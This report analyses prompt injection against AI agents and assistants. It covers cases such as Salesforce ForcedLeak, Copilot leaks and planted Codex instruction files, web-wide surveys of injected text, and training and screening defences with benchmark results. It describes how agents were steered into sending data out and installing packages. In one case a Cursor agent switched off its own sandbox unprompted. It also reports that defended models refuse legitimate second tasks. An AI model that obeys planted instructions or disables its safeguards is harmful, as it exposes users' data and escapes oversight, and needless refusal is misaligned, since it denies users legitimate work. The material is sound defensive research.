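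Salesforce's content security policy allowed requests only to listed domains, but one of those domains had expired and was for sale. BeyondMachines reports that the researchers registered it for $5. The policy checked the domain's name and not its owner, so it still allowed the agent to send data there.

Noma reported the ForcedLeak vulnerability to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. According to a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce introduced stricter checks 42 days later, on 8 September, and the case became public on 25 September. Salesforce took back the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for everything its agents send. Noma had attributed the flaw to the model's failure to tell data from instructions, but neither change alters the model.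 The agent may still follow instructions in the form, but it should no longer be able to send the result to an untrusted address.

This was also a demonstration, with no known victim. The title *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* (Dissent, 2025) suggests a real theft, but the article describes only a method that attackers could have used. It also mentions that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its AI agent security platform.

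### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. Many of them look in their working folder for a plain text file of instructions, which developers use to explain a project. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding such a file in a customer's Downloads folder, with instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install a malicious software package.

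Unlike the attacks on Copilot and Salesforce, this one came from a real attacker. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever's software stopped the installation and that nobody knows how the file got into the folder. A website can save a file to Downloads without the user's permission, and Codex follows instruction files in any folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program but have no such check for a text file whose instructions a program will follow.

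In Forever's tests, Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts, mostly with a harmless stand-in for the package. Codex also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects ran the attacker's command as well. The researchers wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code, which about half the time sent the user's login token to a server they controlled. Because the files and goals differed, the two rates don't show how much safer one agent is than the other. The researchers did say Claude was much harder to fool.

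The public library that hosted the malicious package has since removed it, which protects developers from that package but not from the next one.

Forever also tested the web browsers built into five coding tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes an attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in which a web page hid a command behind a button. The agent asked the developer for permission to run the command. When Cursor's sandbox blocked it, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. A safeguard that the agent can switch off may therefore fail even when the attacker hasn't planned a way around it.

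Cursor patched its flaw on 1 October. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports about files that could read the rest of the disk, because developers must first confirm that they trust the project folder. Gal Weizman, a Forever researcher, replied that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone gives it. OpenAI hadn't answered Forever, and neither Codex nor Microsoft's VS Code had a fix by 29 October. The vendors treat that one click as permission for what follows, but Weizman thinks it is almost no evidence of what the developer wants.

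*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes an attack from the same month that did not rely on fooling a model. On 29 October, somebody put a tampered version of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, and it gave the attacker a way to log in to the developer's computer. Cursor said the attack affected no more than 5,000 users, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). None of the prompt injections described above is known to have reached nearly as many people.

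Add-ons for agents can also carry malicious instructions. Between July and October 2026, Ox Security, which sells software security, examined 542,207 open-source components, including MCP servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions appeared in 22% of the servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious, not 22% of all servers. A maker can rewrite a tool description after approval, but Ox found that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it saw, so checks at installation could still have caught many of them.

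### What the vendors changed

Two more attacks on Copilot from 2026 help show what a typical fix looks like. In ChatMate, the victim uploads a document with hidden instructions, and the attacker can then type requests to the victim's Copilot from elsewhere. The code sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine beneath it did, according to a Japanese press report, HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. The security company Rubrik found the way out of the sandbox, and Microsoft paid the company $48,000 for reporting it. The other attack, CoSnitch, combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

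| Attack | What let the data or commands through | Published change |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Automatic loading from an address | Rules on where images may load from |
| ForcedLeak | An expired domain on a trusted list | Domain recovered, trusted list enforced for agents |
| ReLeak | Bing, processing of saved files, code sandbox | Three patches, contents mostly unpublished |
| ChatMate | Software that isolates programs in Microsoft's cloud | That software repaired |
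| CoSnitch | Links and memory | Patch on Microsoft's servers, contents unpublished |
| Codex instruction file | Trust in a folder, installation of packages | Malicious package removed from the public library |

The details of four changes in the table are public, and none of the four altered a model. They changed image rules, a list of addresses, cloud software and a package library. This fits David C's doubt that the model's confusion can be fixed, because if it can't, vendors have to repair what surrounds the model.

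But there are only four cases, and the way they become public favours this result. The public register lists flaws in particular pieces of software, so a vendor that trains its next model to resist injections better has no single flaw to register and no patch to announce. Microsoft may also have improved its injection classifier between EchoLeak and ReLeak without saying so. The cases are better evidence that vendors can fix links and permissions quickly than that work on the model achieves nothing.

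The two sets of Copilot leaks also show a weakness of this approach. Eighteen months after publishing EchoLeak, the same team attacked the same product through the same kind of email and found three new ways to get data out. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". They have a product to sell, but the two sets of leaks support their conclusion. As long as outside emails can steer Copilot, anyone trying to extract data needs only one service that will contact an outside address, and a large office suite has many.

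No one has shown that a criminal stole data with any of the Copilot or Salesforce attacks. The vendors have an interest in saying so, but the claim is more believable because the discoverers, who would benefit from finding a victim, haven't identified one either. The lack of a known victim is weaker evidence that no theft took place, because a request to a trusted domain looks normal in a firm's logs. SecurityWeek notes that ForcedLeak had a good chance of going undetected for this reason.

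### Planted text on the open web

The public web is the easiest place to search for prompt injections planted by criminals. The most careful count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a paper by university and independent researchers. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches, because many pages that contain such phrases only explain prompt injection.

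The search found 9,676 pages with confirmed injections, or about 8 in every million. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample, roughly one in 87,000. The true figure must be higher, because the search would miss unusual wordings and languages other than English, and a site can hide its injection from visitors that don't look like AI agents.

Most of the authors were not trying to rob anyone. In about 81% of cases the site's own operator had planted the text, while comments and other posts by users accounted for under 2%. The researchers added results from two other search services, which brought the total to 15,387 injections, and sorted them by purpose. An injection could have more than one:

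| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

The attacks usually targeted crawlers that copy web pages, apparently to keep them away. An email assistant with access to a bank account faces a different kind of attacker, so these proportions are weak evidence about the attacks that arrive in its inbox.

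Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by giving 13 models 100 pages, each in four formats, and asking for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. In six of those 81 runs, the model identified the injection but still followed it. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Developers may convert pages to plain text just to shorten the input, but this also removes formatting that could warn the model that a sentence was invisible to human readers.

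Most of these injections were crude, 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the models had no tools to misuse. The result covers the text that people have planted so far, not what a skilled attacker could achieve against an agent.

Google searched the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. Gemini sorted the suspicious pages, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, instructions to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, which mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

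People usually cite Google's report for its finding that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. An increase of eight pages could easily be chance, or one person with several websites. Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither Google's report nor *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimates how common injections are.

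Criminal interest appears to be growing. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. These efforts may or may not have succeeded.

The security company Forcepoint described ten injections from live websites in April 2026. One asked any agent that read the page to send $5,000 through a payment service, and another to delete files. Sewani concludes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes". But the report documents only the text on the pages and does not show that any agent obeyed it. Several of the ten also look like jokes or tests, including one that asks for a poem about corn and another labeled "AI funnies".

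Sewani also takes the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised attackers. This is doubtful, because in the larger count site owners with no criminal purpose also reused the same few templates. The report ends with an assurance to Forcepoint's customers that the company's product protects them.

The strongest sign that criminals are seeking money comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a mid-2026 report by Zscaler, another security company. Zscaler found a website that posed as the documentation for a programming library. Its hidden text told AI agents they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. A Zscaler executive told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small sums to stay within agents' spending limits.

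Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and sent it to the site in a sandbox with no real money. The agent paid when running on 4 of 26 models. A second site posed as a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings and contained a request that AI systems treat it as the genuine one. Two of the 26 models accepted it as genuine under some conditions, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

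Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", although they come from its own sandbox. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public list of AI incidents, goes further and says that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't establish any losses. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media notes that none matched the amount the site requested. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent was fooled, because the page offered human visitors the same ways to pay.

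## The case for training models to resist

Zscaler's agent had the same tools whichever model it ran on, but it paid the fake licence fee with only 4 of the 26 models. Some of the other 22 may have been too weak to complete a payment. Still, the best result for a firm is a model that reads a planted instruction and carries on with the user's task, and developers try to train models to do this.

One advantage of training a model to resist prompt injection is that every product built on the model gets that resistance. Microsoft closed one route by which data could leave Copilot after EchoLeak, and had to close three more after ReLeak. None of the four would have mattered if Copilot's model had ignored the instructions in the emails. The same resistance would help protect a coding tool or a browser built on that model, even if its makers had never thought about prompt injection.

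Training also avoids taking functions away from the user. An assistant that isn't allowed to open links can't fetch an invoice from a supplier's portal, and one that isn't allowed to write to outsiders can't reply to them. A model that resists injections can keep all its tools, provided the training hasn't taught it to refuse legitimate tasks.

The biggest advantage of training a model to resist may be that the model can use judgement. An assistant should follow an invoice's instruction to look up the amount in the customer portal, but not a further instruction to upload the firm's other invoices there. A fixed rule about senders or websites would treat the two instructions alike, because both come from the same sender and concern the same website. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built their tests from cases like this.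 In one, a planted instruction tells an agent that is sorting email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Marking messages as read is part of the agent's job, so a rule against it would break the product, and the agent can recognise the harm only if it has some grasp of what the user wants.

### What each method trains on

Each method further trains (fine-tunes) a finished language model on examples in which trusted and untrusted text conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an invoice that contains a planted line telling the reader to approve it, and the right response is to summarize the invoice without approving it.

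*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main published methods. The last row of the table is OpenAI's method, which it announced in *GPT-Red* (2026).

| Method | What it trains on | What the training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Prompts that mix text of different rank | Following the system prompt over lower-ranking text |
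| StruQ | Prompts with separate fields for instructions and data | Following the instruction field and not the data field |
| SecAlign | Prompts paired with a desirable and an undesirable answer | Making the desirable answer the more likely of the two |
| Meta SecAlign | The same kind of pairs, for a large general-purpose model | The same |
| Self-play with GPT-Red | Attacks that another model invents during the training | Resisting the attack and finishing the original task |

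Instruction hierarchy training teaches models the order of authority that chat templates are supposed to express. StruQ, short for structured queries, is modelled on parameterised database queries. It puts instructions and data in separate fields marked by reserved separators. As with ASIDE, the model still has to learn to treat the two differently.

SecAlign adds an undesirable answer to the training example. For the invoice above, the desirable answer is the summary and the undesirable one is the approval. Ordinary fine-tuning could show the model only the summary. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the summary relative to that of the approval, so the model also learns what to avoid.

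These methods can learn only from the attacks in their training examples. Adversarial training tries to overcome this limit by producing new attacks as the model improves. OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earn theirs for resisting and completing their original tasks. If the defenders didn't have to complete their tasks, they could earn the reward every time by refusing everything.

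The attacker seems strong. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier public competition, using scenarios the attacker had not trained on. It succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. It also succeeded against a live system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting a product's price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

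Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. According to OpenAI's own figures, one type of attack, in which the planted text poses as the model's reasoning, fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. This attack exploits the weakness that Ye and colleagues found, in which models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, so training can at least reduce that weakness. In its own tests, OpenAI also found no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6 Sol and no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

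### Results in the system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results for indirect injection from OpenAI's automated attacks and from 1,810 attacks run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Gray Swan had collected those attacks in public competitions earlier in the year. It also publishes a tracker that compares models from many developers. The table combines the system card's results with tracker figures from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

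| Model | Test | Attempts counted | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average for one attempt | Not stated | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average for one attempt | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks | At least one success in 15 | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks | At least one success in 15 | Enabled | 8.5% |
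| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | At least one success in 15 | Not stated | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker | At least one success in 15 | Not stated | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | At least one success in 15 | Not stated | 94.3% |

Astra looks forty times safer in one row than in the other, mostly because the rows count different things. If every attempt in Gray Swan's test had the same chance of success, Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and Sol's 27.0% would mean about 2.1%. These conversions are rough because the 8.5% is an average across scenarios, and it could also come from a few scenarios where attacks nearly always succeed.

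Gray Swan's figures are better evidence than OpenAI's automated tests, which use the same attacker that helped to train the model. But Gray Swan's figures have weaknesses too. Astra ran with its safeguards enabled, so protections outside the model may explain some of its improvement over Sol. The attacks were also a fixed set, and none were written specifically for Astra. Finally, Gray Swan shares attacks from its competitions with the laboratories concerned to help them improve their models, so some of the test attacks may resemble ones already used in training.

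OpenAI also exposed the two models to a simulated message board whose posts urged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had designed and revised this test to provoke failures, so 52% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in normal use. But the difference between the models suggests that the improvement extends to messages from other agents.

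The tracker shows that a model's resistance depends heavily on who trained it. Gemini 4 Argon and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL are both current models, but an attacker with 15 tries would break Nemotron about forty times as often as Gemini. Many firms run open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron or Moonshot's Kimi on their own machines, and they can't assume that these models have any of the resistance described here. The Gemini figure may not reflect training alone. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that the company surrounds the model with separate classifiers and fixed rules on outgoing links, because no detector catches every attempt.

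New models don't necessarily resist attacks better than older ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found its later GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and had to adjust them. Jailbreaks are prompts that users write to get help a model should refuse. They differ from injections, but developers train against both in similar ways.

### A public competition against 13 models

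In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on a three-week competition for human attackers, which Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

The 41 scenarios, which the researchers call behaviours, included 18 for agents that use tools such as email, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had one place where the attacker could insert text. An attack succeeded only if the text made the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, kept the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

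No model withstood every attack. These are the rates that Dziemian and colleagues discuss individually:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

The other eight models fell within this range, with OpenAI's GPT-5 models towards the lower end. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates.

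The results favour training models to resist attacks. Scores on a hard science exam were a poor predictor of resistance, which varied a lot depending on the company that trained the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Google seems to have made its next model more resistant. In a later rerun of a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

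Other results are less encouraging. Although attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time, attackers broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Attacks also succeeded more often when it operated a screen (1.1%) than when it used other tools (0.6%). For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 16.2% and 8.9%. A model's resistance therefore carries over to new products, but not always in full.

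One of the 13 models was SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained by the preference method described above. The collection of successful attacks included 217 against SecAlign-70B and 44 against Opus 4.5. It held at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, so attackers must have broken SecAlign-70B in at least 25 scenarios. The competition did not include the same model without this training, so the training may have helped but still fallen well short.

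The researchers also tested whether an attack on one model works on another by running all 2,679 attacks on each model that could accept them. Attacks that had broken weak models seldom worked on strong ones. Of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none beat Opus 4.5 and 1% beat Sonnet 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. One participant's 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

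An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model a firm uses, because an attack that beats the most resistant model has a fair chance of working on the others. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness comes from how models in general learn to follow instructions, and they call for defences in the surrounding system as well.

They also warn against treating their rates as the risk in real use. The participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action to aim for, down to the details of the tool call. A criminal writing to the invoice assistant would have to guess most of this. Vendors also switched off their filters at the researchers' request. The rates are therefore an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single-turn attack.

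That bound misses some of the harm, because an attack that did its damage openly usually counted as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 between 1% and 3%. If the action is a bank transfer, the agent's honest confirmation afterwards may come too late. Participants also had only one turn, so an attacker who can adapt to the agent's replies might do better.

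Anthropic, whose models came out best, proposed the competition and commented on its design. Participants saw the models under random names, which removes the most obvious way to favour one.

### Learning the look of an attack

A model can score well on such tests by learning a shortcut. If most attacks in its training examples come late in the prompt, it can avoid them by treating whatever comes late as untrusted. Li and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in January 2026, using only harmless prompts. They compared two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, with versions trained with StruQ and SecAlign.

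In the main experiment, they put two unrelated questions in one prompt and scored the answers separately. The questions came from three standard exams: 100 on science, 1,204 on general knowledge and 30 on mathematics. The mathematics problems reveal little about accuracy, because even the original models solved none of them. These are the results for general knowledge, in percent:

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question correct |
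|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 0.5 | 4.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 29.5 |
| Mistral, original | 2.7 | 2.3 | 48.6 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 | 19.1 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 | 3.8 |

The training made the models less useful in one respect, because they answered the first question and then treated the second as an attack. If an employee asks such an assistant to pay the cleaning company and book a window cleaner, it may make the payment but not the booking.

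The experiment is slightly unfair to the defences, because many injections also add a task after the first, and these models had learned to ignore injections. But both questions were legitimate, and a good defence has to handle such cases. Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that resemble attacks to the training data, though they leave open how this would affect the balance between security and usefulness.

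The evidence for two other shortcuts is weaker. The original models refused 7.1% (Llama 3) and 2.7% (Mistral) of 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. Three of the trained versions refused between 12% and 16%, and the fourth refused none. Increases as large as the 50% cited in the abstract appeared only in separate filtering programs.

Li and colleagues also report that accuracy fell on topics absent from the training examples. However, five of the six averages they give for this result match those from the two-question experiment, so the same refusals probably explain most of the fall.

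It is uncertain whether the big laboratories' models take the same shortcuts. Self-play should discourage them, because a defender that drops half of a legitimate request loses its reward, and OpenAI's finding that refusals did not increase supports this. But a general test of refusals may contain few prompts with two tasks. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. If he is right, current models still judge instructions partly by how they look.

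### Clerks and models

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that better training data would not solve prompt injection. Engineers fixed older kinds of injection by making the machine enforce a difference between data and instructions. Some processors, for example, tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the tags. A language model has no such difference to enforce, he argued, so training it to prioritize instructions over data is an attempt to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't make. Such training can make an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it will fail.

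This doesn't lead him to dismiss training. He recommends techniques that make injection harder, but tells firms to be wary of blocking known bad phrases and of products that claim to stop injection. He concludes that some risk will remain, and that a firm that can't tolerate it may be using a language model for the wrong job.

A defender of training can reply that people have no such boundary either. A clerk reads her manager's memo and a swindler's letter with the same brain. She can look for clues such as a familiar voice or a letterhead, but swindlers can fake those. Banks still let clerks make payments, because experience and training make most of them hard to fool. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI now sees prompt injection as similar to social engineering, in which a criminal deceives an employee into helping.

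The reply shows that a missing boundary doesn't by itself make a system unfit for use. But David C's narrower claim still stands, because clerks do get fooled. The comparison also makes models look safer than they are. A clerk who gets forty strange letters in a week becomes suspicious, while a model may read each one with no memory of the others. A swindler can often rent the same model and practise on it for hours, which he can't do with a copy of the clerk. And thousands of firms may rely on one model with one set of blind spots, whereas clerks differ from one another. Even with clerks, banks don't rely on training alone, and they require a second signature on large payments.

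### One thousand attacks at 0.5%

Opus 4.5 fell to 0.5% of the attempts in the competition. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacks are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.005 and *n* at 1,000, this is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. The attacker should expect about five successes. Even 139 attacks would give him a better than even chance of one. The same calculation for other rates gives:

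| Success rate per attack | At least one success in 100 attacks | At least one success in 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.21% | 19.0% | 87.8% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The second row uses Astra's rate against OpenAI's automated attacks. The third uses the rate at which GPT-Red's direct injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The article also notes that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. To keep the risk of at least one success in 1,000 attacks to 1%, a model would have to resist all but about one attack in 100,000.

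The relevant number here is how many attacks an agent reads, not how many documents. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 web pages in every million, so an agent that opened pages at random would need to read about 125 million to encounter 1,000 injections. An inbox is different because anyone who knows the address can choose how many attacks to send.

The attacks may also not be independent, because a given wording may work either every time or never. If one wording in 200 works and a criminal sends the same email 1,000 times, there is only a 0.5% chance that any succeed, but in that case all 1,000 do. The expected number of successes is still five. A firm therefore can't tell from the average rate whether to prepare for frequent small losses or a rare disaster, and if many firms use the same model, the disaster could hit them all at once.

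Real attacks seem to lie between these extremes. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. By comparison, only 0.5% to 1.3% of first attempts succeeded against the Claude models. Once an attacker has found a wording that works half the time, sending it in ten more emails gives him a 99.9% chance of at least one further success, provided the repeats are independent and nobody has noticed.

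Attack attempts may also not be independent because somebody at the firm might notice the early ones, which would help the firm. David C advises firms to log their agents' tool calls and investigate the ones that fail, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. That works if the attacker makes those early mistakes on the firm's own system. But if he rents the same model and perfects the email there, the first attack in the firm's logs may be the one that succeeds.

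## The case for screening what goes in and out

A firm that rents its model can't retrain it when a new kind of attack appears, but it can check the text that goes in and out. A screening program reads each email, web page or tool result before the model does, or checks the model's output before it takes effect. It can then pass the text on, mark it, remove part of it, block it or alert a person.

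Defenders of screening favor it mostly for practical reasons. A firm can add it to a product it already runs. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) added filters to a customer-support chatbot without changing the model, and the filters added a median delay of 61 milliseconds. A filter's supplier can also update it soon after seeing a new attack, without waiting for the next model. Filters also raise alerts, whereas a model that quietly ignores a planted instruction protects the firm but may leave it unaware of the attack.

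Microsoft began offering a filter of this kind to email customers in July 2026. Its notice to them, *MC1422060* (2026), describes a check for emails whose text tries to manipulate AI assistants. The check is on by default for firms with the required licence. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that the service treats such emails as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them. Microsoft says this happens before delivery, so an assistant that searches the inbox would not find them.

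### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting is the mildest form of screening, because it changes outside text without judging it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions that they developed at Microsoft:

| Version | What the software does to an email before the model reads it |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts special symbols at the start and end |
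| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a special character |
| Encoding | Rewrites the whole text in a standard code, such as base64, that the model can decode |

In each version, the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model never to obey instructions in the marked text. Datamarking and encoding carry the signal through the whole passage, much as ASIDE does inside the model.

Hines and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 synthetic documents with GPT-3.5 Turbo and two other models of the time. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half. Datamarking cut it from roughly 50% to 3.1% when the model summarised documents, and the rate was 8.0% when it answered questions about them. With encoding, the rates were 0% and 1.8%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made decoding mistakes and did much worse on its ordinary tasks. GPT-4 could handle the encoded text on most tasks.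 The abstract's claim of a rate below 2% with minimal impact therefore holds only for a model that decodes well.

The attacks in this test were easy to recognise. Each was an instruction to the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. This made scoring simple, but such instructions don't resemble an email that an attacker might write to get an invoice paid.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper, reports experiments in which the marks inserted by spotlighting helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. This casts doubt on whether the model learns to distrust marked text. If it doesn't, the protection may not extend to every wording, as it should if the model had learned that distrust.

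### Classifiers and internal signals

A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that its developer trains on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score, and the firm chooses the score at which the classifier raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless documents.

Ahmed and colleagues use classifiers on both the chatbot's input and its output. A classifier and a list of known attack phrases are used to check the user's message, and a simpler scanner checks retrieved documents. Other checks search the chatbot's answer for harmful content and for passages that closely resemble the confidential system prompt before it is sent. An output check can catch an attack regardless of how it entered. But checking only the final reply isn't enough for an agent, which may already have sent a payment by then.

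Combined with labels showing where each passage came from, these filters cut the average attack success rate across three models from 71.4% to 11.3%. The best single-layer defence left it at about 39%. False alarms affected 4.8% of harmless queries. The paper describes an evaluation on 5,080 samples, but its results come from a test portion of 508. Only 224 of those were harmless, so the false alarm rate rests on about 11 cases. The harmless samples were also customers' questions, which reveal little about how often the filter would flag a harmless document.

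Other detectors look at how the model reacts to a text. TaskTracker, from Microsoft, reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text, for signs that it has drifted from the user's task. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, built a detector called Rennervate that reads attention, the weights that determine how much each word the model writes draws on each earlier word. It works like this:

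1. The model begins its answer, and Rennervate records how strongly up to 32 tokens of that answer draw on each token of the outside text.
2. A small network uses this record to judge whether each outside token belongs to an injected instruction.
3. Rennervate averages the judgements of neighbouring tokens, so that one mistake doesn't decide the result.
4. If more than five tokens in a row look injected, it raises an alarm. It can also delete the suspicious tokens and let the model answer from what remains.

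On Llama 3, deleting those tokens cut the attack success rate from 60.8% to 0.2%. But many of the planted instructions were trivial questions, such as what the first month of the year is, in texts about something else. On five combinations of unfamiliar tasks, Rennervate's accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 100%, depending on the combination and the model. Guessing would score 50%. Rennervate also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a firm that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't have.

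### Running the task without the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of the same agent, because an agent under an attacker's control depends less on what its user asked for. When the invoice assistant proposes a tool call, MELON pauses the call and gives the model the same tool results with a neutral request, such as to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If this second run produces a similar tool call, MELON treats the original call as coming from the outside text and stops the agent.

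If a planted line tells the assistant to upload the firm's other invoices, the upload would appear in both runs, so MELON would stop it. A search of the supplier records should appear only in the real run, because only the employee's request calls for it.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with four fixed types of attack. These are the results for GPT-4o, in percent:

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
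|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 69.1 | 16.1 |
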